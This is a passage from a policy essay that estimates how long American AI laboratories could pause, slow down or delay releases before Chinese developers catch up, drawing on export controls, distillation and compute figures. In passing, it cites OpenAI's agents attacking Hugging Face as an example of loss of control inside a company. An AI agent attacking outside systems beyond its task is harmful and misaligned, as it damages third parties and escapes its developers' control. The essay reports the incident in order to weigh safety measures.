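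Cutting American computing power by half is consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion, but cutting it by three quarters could eliminate the whole lead. Both cases assume a one-off cut, after which American computing power keeps growing as fast as China's. If it were instead capped at a fixed level while China's doubled each year, the lead would shrink by up to 3.25 months a year.

Epoch points out that companies with more computing power can run more of the best AI systems to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead. Under a limit on automated research, the leaders would give up this extra lead, which they have only begun to gain, but keep their existing one, at least until Chinese developers could automate their own research.

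Suppose American companies are ready to automate AI research now but keep working at their current pace instead, and Chinese developers reach the same point seven months later, automate, and double their speed. They would close the seven-month gap in another seven months, so the American lead would last 14 months in all. The speedup would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers have fewer chips to run automated researchers.

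### Holding finished models for longer

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies build as fast as before but test finished models for longer before releasing them. Suppose they hold each model for six extra months. If Chinese developers depend entirely on released American models, their own models arrive six months later. They stay seven months behind released American models but fall 13 months behind the models in American laboratories. If they don't depend on released models at all, they stay seven months behind the laboratories and only one month behind released models.

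The real American lead doesn't shrink in either case. ChinaTalk expects the first case to be closer to the truth, since it estimates that drafting is worth about six months. But during the hold, followers could still distil older models, hire researchers or steal a model. American companies might also lose customers to Chinese models nearly as good as the ones they had released, though ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost revenue would go to China.

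Holding a model longer before release gives testers time to find dangerous capabilities before the public can misuse them. It does much less to prevent loss of control inside the company, because capabilities keep growing and the company may already be using the new model. A later release date would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face. A longer hold would also lengthen the lag between developing a capability and deploying it, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

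### Followers who stop needing a leader

If the leading developers stopped, Chinese developers would still have their own researchers and chips. Commentators sometimes compare Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can never overtake the boat, but the comparison fails in this case because a skier sinks when the boat stops.

Some Chinese developers are also making their own advances. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described new designs by DeepSeek and Moonshot that process long texts with much less computing power (Chan). Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times its size. ChinaTalk counters that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones, and that American companies benefit from the Chinese ones too. This is a good reason to doubt that China would overtake a leader that keeps advancing.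 It is less reassuring if the leader has stopped, because a slower follower can then overtake it by continuing to improve.

Chinese developers could have less computing power in the next year. Since 19 November, American rules have required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. At the same 3.25 months per doubling, losing remote access would set China back by about 1.3 months on average, and losing smuggled chips as well would set it back by 2.8 months.

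Individual companies differ widely from those averages. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and a person familiar with its operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year if it lost all access. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips.

Anthropic has argued that blocking both distillation and access to American chips could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The figures above imply a lead of about 16 months if the restrictions worked perfectly. Anthropic would benefit commercially from those restrictions, and past ones have not fully worked.

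In the longer term, China may make enough of its own chips. Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. Epoch thought in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years but was less sure about what would follow. American companies may therefore be able to slow down more safely in 2027 than in 2030.

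China could also pool its existing chips. The AI Futures Project notes that the United States and China both divide their chips among many companies. If five American companies shared their country's computing power equally and China put all of its own into one project, that project would have about as much as each American company. Setting it up would take time, but a long American pause would give the Chinese government that time and a reason to do it.

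### One company pausing alone

Close domestic rivals depend less on one another than followers depend on leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have enormous computing power and do their own frontier research, so if one stopped, the other two would lose little. Chinese developers would also lose little, because they could distil from the models that the other two kept releasing. Premise 2 is therefore close to true when a single company slows down, even if it is wrong about a slowdown by all the leaders.

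A company that paused alone would still have a leader's computing power when it returned, and it could catch up more easily by copying whatever its rivals had shown to work in the meantime. This would reduce its long-run losses, but wouldn't help it finish first if the race ended during the pause.

### How long a pause could last

If all the American leaders stopped completely and Chinese developers kept their full speed, a seven-month lead would be gone in seven months. But if half of the Chinese developers' position depends on help that their own computing power can't yet replace, they might make little progress until their own resources caught up, and reach today's American level only after 13 to 14 months. In either case, the lead would last twice as long if American companies went at half speed instead of stopping.

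| Kind of slowdown | If rivals keep their full speed | If rivals must replace what they gained by following |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company stops developing | about seven weeks, perhaps longer | the same, since its domestic rivals don't depend on it |
| All American leaders stop | 7 months | 13 to 14 months |
| All American leaders go at half speed | 14 months | about 27 months |
| All American leaders hold models for six extra months | real lead stays at 7 months | real lead grows to about 13 months |

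The seven weeks start with the release of the world's best model, so a company that paused later would have less time. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead to account for unreleased models, which would let a complete stop last two months longer, or a half-speed slowdown four months longer. If the lead is only two or three months, as the Asia Society estimates, a complete stop could last only that long.

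Two years at half speed would give American companies one extra year for alignment, the lower end of what Amodei wanted. They would still be ahead afterward only if their rivals depended heavily on following them. Under the same condition, stopping completely for a year would also leave them ahead, but by only a month or two.

The US government may also refuse to use its lead to slow down. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and that they should keep that lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. A government that always wants a larger lead will never think it is far enough ahead to slow down, even if its rivals would slow down too.
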